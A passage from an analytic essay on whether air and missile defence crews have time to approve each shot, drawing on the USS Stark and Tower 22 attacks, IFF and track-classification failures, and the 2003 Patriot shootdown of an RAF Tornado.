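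A ballistic missile climbs high above the horizon, so radars and other sensors may detect it soon after launch. Bertuccelli gave flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. He estimated that Patriot needed about 20 seconds to detect the launch, 10 to 60 for the crew to verify and identify the target, and 20 to select a launcher and load data into the interceptor. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, which seems to fit comfortably within even the shorter flight.

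It fits less well once the geometry comes in. The interceptor can reach the missile only near the end of its arc, and it has to do so well away from the people below, because debris or an intact warhead will keep falling. Suppose that a battery's radar picks up a missile at 100 kilometres, that the interceptor must meet it at least 10 kilometres out, and that the two fly at 1,500 and 1,000 metres per second. Treating the path as a straight line, the formula leaves 50 seconds. Bertuccelli's 20 seconds for the launcher reduce that to 30, and his range for verification and identification runs from 10 to 60. A quick crew would make it and a slow one would not. (The speeds and distances are again illustrative, and his own figures were rough estimates.)

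The one detailed estimate from recent combat is shorter still. In a CBS interview quoted by The Palestine Chronicle, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then deputy commander of CENTCOM, said that a Houthi missile took about 75 seconds from launch to impact and that a destroyer captain had "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide. In Rev's transcript, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, he puts the speed of a ballistic missile at about 3,000 miles an hour. At that speed a missile covers roughly 60 miles in 75 seconds, so his figure fits a launch from a nearby coast. Some Houthi missiles could reach about 300 miles, and a launch from that distance would take several times as long to arrive.

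Cooper's figures support the speed argument less than they seem to, because the captains he described did make the decision in the ten seconds or so they had. According to a CBS News article on the same interview, four American warships in the area had by then shot down more than a dozen Houthi ballistic missiles. The article does not give the mode their systems were in, so some of those shots may have been automatic. If none were, a trained crew can approve a shot at a ballistic missile in time, at least when the missile comes alone and the crew expects it.

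A crew that expects an attack can work out beforehand what a launch will look like, so it needs less time to recognise one. Defense One (2025) reported Cooper's account of the destroyer USS Stockdale, whose crew used data from a headquarters ashore to adjust the ship's radar and tactics at least three times in the six to nine hours before it sailed into danger. Such readiness is hard to keep up, though. The Houthis attacked American warships 170 times in 15 months, or about once every two or three days across all the ships in the area.

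Hawley objects to a human role in these engagements partly because they are complex. The computer has to predict the arc, choose a launcher and time the launch, and no person could do that by hand. This is a reason to automate the calculations, but a system can do all of them and still wait for a person to press a button. Whether it can wait that long depends on the time budget.

### USS Stark: minutes that nobody used

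On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired a weapon. Three days later her captain, Glenn Brindel, said that a lookout had not seen the missile until it was close and "only a few seconds" remained. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, he explained that the crew normally kept Phalanx out of automatic mode because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. He said they were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit.

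On this account, the Stark is an almost perfect example of the speed argument, because its captain kept a person in charge of the gun to protect passing aircraft and that person ran out of time.

The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, found otherwise. The U.S. Navy (2018) has made public a redacted copy with a timeline in local time:

- At 20:50 the Phalanx operator left for the toilet without telling the officer in charge of the ship's defence.
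- At 21:01 Stark's crew began a continuous track of the jet on radar.
- At 21:03, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, a sailor asked to send it a radio warning. The officer told him to wait.
- At 21:05 the jet turned towards the ship from about 32 nautical miles. Nobody noticed.
- At 21:07 the jet fired its first missile. The officer now noticed the turn, while a lookout reported a bright light on the horizon and took it for something on the surface.
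- At 21:08 the jet fired again, and the crew sent two radio warnings.
- At 21:09 the lookout called out an incoming missile, but his report did not reach the officer. The first missile struck, and the second followed within about 30 seconds.

The crew had been tracking the jet for about eight minutes when the first missile struck. That was about four minutes after the turn and two minutes after the first launch. Even those last two minutes are longer than the 83 seconds in the illustrative calculation.

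According to Sharp, Phalanx was on stand-by throughout the attack, and nobody had even switched it to the manual anti-aircraft mode. In a slightly different timeline published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the crew put it on stand-by at about 21:08, but it could not have fired in either version. Brindel said he had been in the command centre, but according to Sharp he was in his cabin until the first missile hit.

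The gun had also intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire, and the fault was still there when Stark left port that morning. Brindel knew about it but did not report it to higher command, because his combat systems officer had told him the gun would work in an override mode and the suspect part was on order. The crew had not test-fired the gun since 22 March, although the maintenance schedule called for monthly firing. Some of them wrongly believed they needed an approved gunnery area to test-fire it. The ship also did not turn to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

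Automatic mode might not have saved Stark by itself, because the gun could have failed or the ship's own structure could have blocked its fire. But Sharp concluded that the combat system as a whole, "if properly employed", could have prevented the first hit. The Navy blacked out the opinions section in the public copy, but the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quoted the conclusion when the report first came out.

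Stark is thus better evidence of inattention than of too little time to decide. The officers assumed that the Iraqi jet would fly past, as others had, and did not use the minutes they had. A supporter of automatic fire can fairly reply that this strengthens the case for it, because an automatic gun does not depend on an officer noticing that a jet has turned. That is a real advantage, but the ship would have had to accept the risk to passing aircraft that Brindel named for the whole patrol.

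### Tower 22: an enemy drone and no weapon to stop it

On 28 January 2024, a drone struck the living quarters of Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day, in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported that two unnamed officials thought the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at the same time. The officials said that, as a result, nobody had tried to shoot it down.

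This would have been the opposite of fratricide, with an enemy escaping because it looked like a friend, and a clear case of human caution leading to deaths. But within about a week, a new military assessment seemed to contradict the first reports, according to The Hill's *Drone that killed US troops in Jordan likely evaded radars*. A Washington Post story reproduced by UAS Vision said the assessment found that the defenders had probably not detected the drone because it flew so low. An airman who had served at the base told The Intercept (2024) that one of its radars was broken 80 per cent of the time, though he was there the year before and may have been describing a different period.

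The Army's full investigation reached a third conclusion, blaming the watch team for failing to "interrogate or assess" an unknown object on radar. Stars and Stripes (2025) carried a Washington Post account based on the report, more than half of which the Army had withheld. The object appeared at about 5:31 in the morning, approaching from the south, while the team was using its powerful camera to follow the American drone as it landed. The explosion came about four minutes later. The team said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too far away to matter.

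The first reports were right that a friendly drone was involved, but it seems to have distracted the team. The investigators did not find that anyone had mistaken the enemy drone for a friendly one. The radars could not tell a drone from other objects, and the night crew was exhausted after long shifts. The investigators also found that the crew did not feel fully able to make important decisions because an enlisted soldier was in charge instead of an officer.

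More importantly, nobody at Tower 22 could have shot the drone down, however quickly they decided. The base had only electronic systems that could disable a drone or push it off course. Four months earlier, Army Central, the headquarters responsible for the region, had refused the base a weapon that could destroy drones. Automatic fire therefore could not have changed the result, although an automatic jammer or alarm might have.

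The four minutes would have mattered most for sounding the alarm. People lose only some sleep to a false alarm, so the threshold for sounding one should be very low. Nobody needs to identify an object before telling people to take cover, so a base can automate its warnings without automating its weapons.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported a similar loss that year, when a drone got past air defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers in an operations centre. The Pentagon confirmed that it was a drone strike while the investigation was still under way. Nobody had yet said whether a crew saw the drone or lacked the time to fire, so we can't tell whether automatic fire would have stopped it. Air defences in Kuwait also shot down the three American F-15Es that year, so they both missed an enemy drone and hit friendly aircraft.

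### Which tracks the argument covers

The argument that attacks come too fast for a person to authorise each shot is strongest for the last layer of defence, for a fast missile that appears late, and for a raid that brings more missiles in one minute than the crew can handle. It may also hold for ballistic missiles when warning is short. It does not hold for a single slow drone that the crew has seen when it is still several minutes away. It is doubtful for a lone missile that travels at 300 metres per second and is picked up by radar at the horizon, because the crew then has eighty seconds, which is enough for a prepared person to look at one track.

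Speed also affects how easily the system can confuse a missile with a jet. No friendly jet flies at 700 metres per second five metres above the sea. If the system has measured the speed and height correctly, automatic fire at such a track carries little risk of fratricide, and a person would have very little time to approve it anyway. Many jets can fly at 250 or 300 metres per second, so the risk of a mistake is greater at those speeds, but a person also has more time to check. Whether the check is worth the delay still depends on how many errors it would catch.

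Having little time to decide is a good reason to fire quickly at a missile, but it isn't evidence that the track is a missile. A crew works out how long it has from what it believes the object to be, so a friendly jet that the computer labels a missile appears to leave the same few seconds as a real one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but no missile was coming, and waiting would have done no harm.

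A ship can use different rules for different layers, with a person approving the long-range shots, where there is time to decide, and the gun firing automatically at whatever gets through. But if the person recognises a returning jet and withholds approval, the jet may fly on towards the ship and come within range of the gun, which selects targets only by their movement. The crew therefore needs a way to stop the gun from firing at the jet, and must use it before the jet comes within range.

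## How a friendly aircraft comes to be classed as a missile

The computer can label a friendly jet as a missile if the jet moves like one for a few seconds. The crew then hurries because of the label, which remains if the battery receives no other information that contradicts it.

### Classification by flight profile

The computer classifies a track by comparing the track's speed, height, heading and angle of descent with stored limits for each kind of object. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes Patriot as using altitude, speed and trajectory to distinguish aircraft from missiles and predict where a missile will land.

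The comparison is fairly easy for a ballistic missile that the radar tracks over much of its arc, because no jet climbs tens of kilometres and then falls. It is harder for an anti-radiation missile, which is usually launched from an aircraft and so starts at an aircraft's height before descending towards a radar. A jet returning to a base protected by a Patriot battery follows much the same path.

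Some geometry shows why the start of a descent is the awkward moment. If an aircraft at height *h* descends at an angle *γ*, its path, extended in a straight line, meets the ground at a distance

*x* = *h* / tan *γ*.

If a jet at 5.5 kilometres descends at 5 degrees, its extended path meets the ground 63 kilometres ahead. At 10 degrees the distance is 31 kilometres, and at 20 degrees it is 15. As the descent steepens, the projected point of impact moves back towards the jet and passes over whatever lies beneath the approach, which may include a radar. When the pilot levels off, the point disappears. A jet may therefore look like a missile for only part of its approach. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer would probably have changed the label if the Patriot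 crew had waited before firing.

Patriot's limits are secret, but the British inquiry called those for anti-radiation missiles "very broad", because they covered the many types in service around the world. The likely reason is that the Army deploys Patriot in many countries and the system needs to recognise whatever missile it meets there, according to McCarthy's MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013).

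Broad limits catch more kinds of missile, and they also take in more of the ways in which aircraft fly. They can even take in movements that no missile on the list would make. Suppose that one missile is slow and steep, flying at 250 to 400 metres per second and diving at 20 to 40 degrees, and another is fast and shallow, at 600 to 900 metres per second and 5 to 20 degrees. If the computer stores one range for speed and one for angle, it needs 250 to 900 metres per second and 5 to 40 degrees to cover both. A jet descending at 260 metres per second and 6 degrees now fits the limits, although neither missile flies like that. (The numbers are invented, and no public source says whether Patriot stores its limits this way.)

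The inquiry thought the limits for classing something as a missile should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. That would protect friendly jets without weakening the battery's defence, provided the intelligence is right. If the enemy has secretly bought a different missile, the computer may class it as an aircraft, and the battery may not defend itself in time. Tighter limits also have to change from one theatre to the next, so someone must load the correct set before each deployment.

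It is also hard to test whether a given set works. According to DOT&E's 2016 assessment, *Patriot*, the Army put off a flight test against an anti-radiation missile until 2021 because it had no suitable target. In ground tests in 2015, mostly with simulated targets, Patriot did not always classify objects correctly.

People can be misled by the same resemblance. In 2024 the crew of USS Gettysburg took a returning F/A-18 for a missile.

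### Why silence is weak evidence

IFF should keep a friendly jet that flies like a missile from being classed as one. The system has five modes, which can work together or separately, and three of them matter here. In Mode 1, the aircraft answers with an unencrypted code, so an enemy who learns the code can send it too. Mode 4 encrypts the exchange, and only a transponder with the right key can answer properly. Mode 5, the military successor to Mode 4, uses newer encryption and signal processing.

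Three months before the invasion of Iraq, all four American services approved the ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual that called Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friendly aircraft. The manual was about what to do when Mode 4 did not work normally, so the services knew it might fail. The Defense Science Board (2005) later wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

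A friendly aircraft can fail to reply for many reasons. Its transponder may have lost power without any warning in the cockpit, as the Tornado's probably did. The aircraft may lack the current key, or the battery may lack the codes to interrogate it, as happened with Mode 1 at the battery that shot the Tornado down. Hills can block the signal, and replies from two aircraft flying close together can overlap. The crew may have set the transponder to standby over enemy territory and forgotten to switch it back.

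The interrogator can also be at fault. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* reports that an Aegis ship in a 2013 joint test could not get its Mode 5 interrogator running on time because the published start-up instructions were wrong. In the Patriot tests of 2015 and 2016, new software made the system send too many queries and seemed to make its IFF perform worse than in the previous version.

The weight given to silence should depend on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. If a fraction *r* of them fail to reply and missiles never reply, silence multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 1/*r*. If one friendly aircraft in a hundred is silent, the odds rise a hundredfold. In 2003, however, there were about 41,000 friendly flights, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. One per cent of those flights is 410, so silent friendly flights would still have outnumbered the missiles by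 about 46 to 1. With one in five silent, the ratio would have been more than 900 to 1.

A missing IFF reply is persuasive only when other evidence also points to a missile. The computer's label is not fully independent evidence, because Patriot already uses the lack of a reply when it classifies a track as an anti-radiation missile. A crew that sees the label, checks IFF and finds no reply may therefore count the same evidence twice. The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have prevented the label.

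Air forces have special procedures for aircraft whose IFF has failed, but a crew can follow them only if it knows about the fault. After the inquiry, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command therefore asked that every aircraft check its IFF with a control station after take-off, and that cockpits have a warning for every kind of IFF failure. A check on the ground would miss a fault that develops in the air.

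### Data links, flight plans and return corridors

A battery that gets no reply can still learn whose aircraft it is from other sources. An airborne warning plane may have followed the jet since take-off and can send its track and identity over a data link. Headquarters also has the day's flight plans, which show roughly where each aircraft should be. For times when Mode 4 had problems, the ALSA manual recommended relying more on data links and changing the rules of engagement and the zones in which each weapon could fire.

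In 2003 these links were poor. The Defense Science Board found that American forces tended to assume that Patriot, Aegis and airborne warning planes routinely shared their tracks, but the communications and the means of matching tracks were "simply not there". A Patriot battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak.

A return corridor does not depend on a radio reply. Commanders publish a route home with set heights and speeds, and batteries treat aircraft that follow it as probably friendly. The Board recommended safe corridors in addition to a repaired Mode 4. Corridors help most when planners know where the batteries are, because a jet descending straight towards a radar looks more like an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado had followed the published heights and speeds, but the planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot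 batteries.

Corridors also have limits. A jet that is damaged or short of fuel may be unable to stay inside the corridor. An enemy who discovers the corridor can send a missile along it. Commanders can change the corridor often to prevent this, but then some aircrews or batteries will be using an outdated one.

### One aircraft, two tracks

When two radars that share tracks each report an object, the computer has to work out whether the reports are of one aircraft or two. It usually merges reports that lie within a certain distance of each other and agree on speed and heading.

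Small errors can stop the computer from merging two reports of the same aircraft. A jet at 250 metres per second moves a kilometre in four seconds, so a report that arrives four seconds late and isn't corrected for the delay puts the jet a kilometre behind its real position. A radar misaligned by one degree misplaces an object 60 kilometres away by another kilometre. If the computer merges only reports within a kilometre of each other, it may show the jet twice. The track from the warning plane carries a friendly identity but the track from the battery's own radar has none, so the crew sees an unknown object near a friend.

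A wider merging distance would remove the duplicate, but with a limit of 3 kilometres, for example, the computer might combine two aircraft flying 2 kilometres apart and give both the identity of one. Tracks can also swap identities when two aircraft cross. The Pentagon's testers saw this often enough in tests of early Mode 5 equipment to list it among the system's deficiencies.

A shared mistake can also look like confirmation. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the battery that shot down the Navy F/A-18 in 2003 took it for a missile and told its headquarters, which also designated the flight path as a missile track. If a headquarters relies on the battery's data, its agreement adds very little evidence that the target is a missile.

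### Tracks with no object behind them

A missile track can also appear when no object is there. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who lived with a Patriot battery during the war, said that crews saw ballistic missiles that "didn't exist at all in time and space". *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) includes his account and adds that other false tracks were friendly American aircraft mislabelled as missiles.

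A possible cause is interference between radars. A radar finds an object's distance by timing its own pulse out and back. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, considered what happens when two similar radars in the same mode illuminate one aircraft. The first radar may pick up an echo of the second radar's pulse and take it for its own. If that echo arrives later than the true one by Δ*t*, the radar shows a second object farther away by

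Δ*R* = *c*Δ*t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond, the figure Postol used, puts the false object 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft on the same line of sight.

This false object can appear to fall even when the aircraft is flying level. On a flat earth, an aircraft at height *h* and distance *R* produces a false object at height *h*(1 + Δ*R*/*R*). Suppose a jet flies away from the radar at a constant height of 9 kilometres and the delay stays the same. When the jet is 10 kilometres away, the false object appears at a height of 22.5 kilometres. When the jet is 20 kilometres away, the false object appears at about 16 kilometres, having fallen more than 6 kilometres in under a minute. Postol argued that with certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, such a track would closely match a ballistic missile's height, speed and rate of descent.

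Postol called this an informed guess, and it should be treated as one, since he was an outsider using estimated battery positions and the Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention interference. Still, the mechanism is physically plausible, and the conditions for it may well have existed. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a research group in Washington, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together. Postol also said that two of the interceptors had changed course considerably to reach friendly jets. That would fit a crew firing at a false track with a real aircraft nearby, but Postol took it as a sign that something was wrong with the interceptor's homing.

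Checking against a second radar in a different place should expose this kind of ghost, because the timing error will usually put it at a different point for each radar. This only works if the two radars can share and match their tracks.

### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the thirty days of the war. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. Those two errors produce very different rates depending on what they are divided by:

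2 / 41,000 = 1 in 20,500 sorties

2 / (9 + 2) = 18 per cent of engagements

A pilot would care most about the first figure, which is roughly the risk on one flight, while a crew about to fire would care more about the second, because nearly one shot in five was at a friendly aircraft. When real missiles are rare, a tiny error rate across all flights can still mean that a large share of shots are fired at friendly aircraft.

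If *E* is the number of friendly aircraft engaged and *M* the number of real missiles engaged, the share of engagements that are against friendly aircraft is *E* / (*E* + *M*). The table shows how this share changes with the number of missiles, first for the two errors of 2003 and then for twenty errors.

| Missiles engaged | Share with 2 errors | Share with 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18% | 69% |
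| 90 | 2.2% | 18% |
| 900 | 0.2% | 2.2% |

If there had been 900 missiles in the same traffic, with the same two errors, about one engagement in 450 would have been against a friendly aircraft. Patriot's automatic operation and its crews' trust in the software suited a war with that many missiles. The Board wrote that the design would be needed for heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1.

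The calculation assumes that the number of errors stays fixed as the number of missiles grows, which favours the system. A heavier attack would create more debris, tire crews more and leave less time to check, so errors might rise too. If they rose in proportion to the missiles, the share would stay at 18 per cent. But commanders might keep friendly aircraft away during a large attack, which would reduce the share.

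The figure of 1 in 20,500 is also simplified because it counts each sortie as one chance of an error. About 60 Patriot units were in the region, so a single flight could pass several of them, and the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. The rate per observation was therefore far lower. But the Air Force restricted Patriot's fire after the second loss, about halfway through the thirty days. If flights were spread evenly, the rate per sortie while batteries were free to fire was closer to 1 in 10,000.

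The nine missiles are only those that Patriot engaged. The Arms Control Association reported that Iraq fired another 14 that Patriot did not engage, some of which were out of range or apparently posed no threat. Including them raises the rate to about one missile for every 1,800 flights, but does not change the share of engagements that involved friendly aircraft. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* puts attacks on friendly targets at three in twelve, which seems to include an incident in which an American jet fired on a Patriot battery.

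The sample is also very small, with two errors in eleven engagements. If the engagements were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval for the share of errors would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. The 18 per cent figure describes what happened in that war and would be a mistake to use as a forecast.

It also does not show that Patriot should have stayed switched off. Three aircrew died in the two shootings, so firing at all eleven tracks was better than firing at none if the nine missiles would together have killed more than three people. It is more useful to ask whether better information could have saved the two aircraft without letting any of the missiles through.

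### Mode 5, IBCS and machine learning

Mode 5 addresses several of the old weaknesses. Its transponders wait a short, random time before replying so that answers from neighbouring aircraft do not overlap. It also has a "lethal interrogation", a last query just before firing, which a transponder answers even on standby. This would help a pilot who had left the transponder on standby by mistake, but not one whose transponder had no power.

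The equipment took a long time to mature. DOT&E reported in 2005 that Navy tests had exposed false targets. A year later, its *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5* warned that sets from different makers might not work together and might fail to prevent fratricide. The 2009 entry under the same title still listed false targets, swapped tracks and poor reliability. By the joint test of 2013, a range of American aircraft and ground equipment could interrogate and answer one another, but Patriot and Aegis needed to improve their use of the lethal interrogation. Some command systems could not pass a Mode 5 identity over Link 16, the main military data link, because they used different versions of its message standard. Details of the Patriot and Aegis problems are classified, so the public can't tell how often a friendly aircraft with Mode 5 still goes unidentified.

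The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) addresses the isolation of batteries by putting Patriot radars, other air defence radars, launchers and control posts on one network, so that a crew can use tracks from a radar other than its own. In a flight test in 2015, a Patriot interceptor hit a low-flying cruise missile using data from a distant radar of another type. The same connections should let a crew check whether a second radar also shows a suspicious track. But a network also has more reports to match, and if it wrongly merges two of them, it can send the mistake to every battery.

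Official results are scarce, and DOT&E's verdict on the latest operational test of IBCS will be classified. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that the test began in June 2025, after faults in the simulations meant to supply realistic threats had delayed it. The Army did not fully fix the faults, and DOT&E expected repeat tests to run into early 2026. Pierce's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (2025) reported a successful missile flight on 2 October 2025. The Army's release of the same title, carried by DVIDS (2025), called that flight the culmination of the test, although the simulated part was unfinished.

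The simulations matter because nobody can fly 41,000 sorties past a battery to look for a rare mistake. ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025) gives the manufacturer's record as 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015. That record is encouraging evidence that the system can hit targets, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9 per cent, and it provides almost no evidence about an error that occurs once in 20,000 friendly flights.

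New radars may improve the tracks themselves. LTAMDS, which will feed IBCS, covers all directions at once. DOT&E finished a classified assessment of it in April 2025, and the Army planned more tests for the following financial year. The Sentinel A4 is meant to classify drones, cruise missiles, helicopters and aircraft. The Army tested it from February to April 2025 and scheduled a second phase for early 2026, but DOT&E doubted that the second phase would be adequate because it would omit some critical capabilities.

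A machine-learning classifier could in principle do better than fixed limits. It would learn from recorded tracks which combinations of speed, height and descent belong to missiles, so it could avoid treating a slow, shallow approach as suspicious just because some missiles are slow and others shallow. DOT&E's 2016 entry on Patriot and its 2026 entry on IBCS describe no such classifier. Developers would have plenty of recordings of ordinary flights to train it on, but few of damaged jets returning without IFF or of real anti-radiation missiles. The classifier would also have to be extremely accurate, because wrongly labelling one friendly flight in a thousand as a missile would produce 41 false missiles in the traffic of 2003, compared with nine real ones.

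## The Patriot engagements of 2003

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot crews in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. They had no general task of shooting at aircraft, so they could fire on a friendly jet only through some mistake about a missile. In both shootings the computer wrongly reported a missile, but people played different parts. On 22 March a crew looked at the computer's label and chose to fire. On 2 April an officer gave an order that he may have meant only as preparation, and the system fired automatically.

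### Tornado ZG710, 22 March

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, after a mission over Iraq. Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main was flying it, with Flight Lieutenant David Williams as navigator. The ground crew had tested the jet's encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the IFF switches on the way back. A Patriot missile hit the jet at 17,938 feet, just after the pilot had begun to descend, and killed both men instantly. It was 23:48 on 22 March in Britain but 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so some accounts give the later date.

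The Patriot crew was protecting ground troops and watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. It had shot one down the day before (FlightGlobal, 2004) and was now monitoring up to 50 tracks. One track was marked as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. It then fired in self-defence, as its rules of engagement allowed against such a missile.

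People launched this missile, though some of the coverage obscures this. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) blamed a system in its headline, although the minister it quoted had said no single cause was to blame. The RAF Board of Inquiry, in the summary that the Ministry of Defence published, described a crew that had about one minute to decide whether to engage and then launched. It did not suggest that automatic mode released the shot. Hawley implies that Patriot units had their automatic mode on at the time, but that mode seems to have covered only ballistic missiles, and the computer had labelled this track as something else.

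The crew could probably have saved the jet by waiting a little longer, because the Board expected the label to change with the flight path. The label was almost certainly new when the crew acted on it, since the start of the descent had triggered it. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the jet was coming down from 23,000 feet, so it had lost about 5,000 feet, or 1.5 kilometres, when the missile struck. At 250 metres per second, that takes about a minute if the jet descends at 6 degrees and half a minute at 12 degrees. The interceptor's flight took up some of this time. FlightGlobal put the range at 25 kilometres, which an interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second would cover in 25 seconds, so the crew would have fired somewhere between 5 and 35 seconds after the descent began. The speeds and angles are guesses, but they suggest that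 the crew fired with a good part of its minute left.

The crew could have waited even if the missile had been real. If an anti-radiation missile had been approaching at 700 metres per second, and the crew had chosen to meet it 5 kilometres from the radar instead of 25, the missile would have needed 29 seconds to fly the extra 20 kilometres. The interceptor's shorter flight would have taken 20 seconds less, so the crew could have launched 49 seconds later. In that time a jet at 250 metres per second flies about 12 kilometres, and one that is coming in to land may well level off or turn. Waiting would have removed the chance of a second shot if the first one missed, which is a real disadvantage but a modest one compared with the loss of two lives.

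According to the Board, the Army trained its crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The Board considered these operators fully trained, although FlightGlobal called them newly trained and The Times called them inexperienced. It criticised the training for concentrating on generic threats and paying too little attention to the weapons Iraq actually had and to recognising false alarms.

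Knowing more about Iraq would have given the crew a reason to doubt the anti-radiation missile label. The Iraqi air force never joined the fighting, and The Times reported that nobody fired an anti-radiation weapon at coalition ground systems during the war. Such a missile usually needs an aircraft to launch it, so a crew with a good view of the airspace could have checked whether there was one.

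This crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, which had the voice and data links the crew lacked. This limited what the crew knew about the surrounding airspace. The Board thought a crew with a wider picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

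The missing links may also explain why the battery had no codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted the lack of codes as a contributory factor, but the codes would have helped only if the fault in the jet's transponder had left Mode 1 working. The transponder had probably lost power, which would have stopped it from answering in any mode, and there was no firm evidence that it had answered any IFF query during the mission.

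Early reports criticised the Tornado crew who were killed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a claim that the jet had failed to return through the zone reserved for friendly aircraft. The Board found that the jet had followed the published speeds and heights, and that the navigator had not switched off the IFF, either by accident or on purpose. It called aircrews' instructions for flying without IFF misleading.

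Central Command, the American headquarters in charge of the war, investigated the loss separately. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that it found the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules and had not been negligent. Nobody faced charges or discipline. Two years later a British coroner called Williams's death "entirely avoidable", according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006).

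Both judgements can be right, because a crew can correctly follow bad rules. The RAF Board found that the rules for anti-radiation missiles were "not robust enough" to stop a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft in self-defence. Under those rules, the crew could treat the computer's label as sufficient evidence of an attack. McCarthy analysed the loss with a method for finding missing constraints between the parts of a system as well as broken parts. This method suits the case because the Tornado's IFF is the only equipment known to have failed.

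### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar, 24 March

In the next incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, in Iraq, according to the Associated Press' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* (2003). The jet fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. According to the Defense Science Board, the jet attacked what looked like an enemy missile system.

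Accounts disagree about the date. FlightGlobal gave it as 25 March. The Associated Press quoted a Central Command spokesman who said on Tuesday 25 March that the incident had happened on Monday. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* put it two days after the loss of the Tornado. The incident was probably announced on 25 March, so 24 March is the more likely date.

The battery's actions are less clear. Government Executive reported that the crew had taken cover and left Patriot to operate automatically, and that the radar had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. The article gave no source for this, and the Central Command spokesman said only that the cause was unclear and that everyone had acted as trained. If the report is true, nobody was there to veto a shot. None of these accounts describes Patriot firing at the F-16. It may not have fired because its automatic mode covered only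 ballistic missiles, or because the F-16's missile hit the radar first.

Two days earlier a Patriot crew had shot down a Tornado, killing both men aboard, because it believed the aircraft was an anti-radiation missile. If The Times is right that Iraq fired no such missiles, the F-16's may have been the only one that any Patriot battery faced in the war, and it hit the radar. Nobody has publicly explained why the battery didn't stop it when the criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado, though an absent crew would be enough to explain it.

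### The precaution after the Tornado

Patriot had difficulty with friendly aircraft before March 2003. Boese, in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, reported that the system targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000, and that simulated engagements of friendly forces happened again in an exercise in April 2002.

Soldiers in the battalion that later shot down the F/A-18 told Riggs (2004, *Blue On Blue*) that they had come close to shooting down a Navy F/A-18 before the invasion. They were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile at their operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. Riggs also cited an internal Army report about a battery in Jordan that had seen false missile tracks before the war. Nobody had passed this on to Patriot units in Kuwait, and according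 to the report, sharing it could have reduced the problem.

The battalion's Echo Battery first heard that the two dead airmen were to blame for the loss of the Tornado. This misleading account gave the soldiers no new reason to distrust their own equipment.

Commanders responded to the loss by keeping launchers on standby, when they cannot fire, while leaving the system in automatic mode. In that mode, Patriot would fire by itself if the computer had labelled a track as a ballistic missile and a launcher was ready. Keeping the launchers on standby prevented this. On paper it looks like a good compromise, because the system kept the full speed of automatic mode up to the moment of firing and a person controlled the last step.

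Its weakness was that an order to bring the launchers to ready could also fire a missile. The order was routine preparation when the screen showed no missile track, but if a track was already there, the system fired. Most weapons have separate commands for "get ready" and "fire", and soldiers learn to give the first early so that they have time to think about the second. An officer who did that here with a track on the screen would launch a missile.

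### F/A-18C, 2 April

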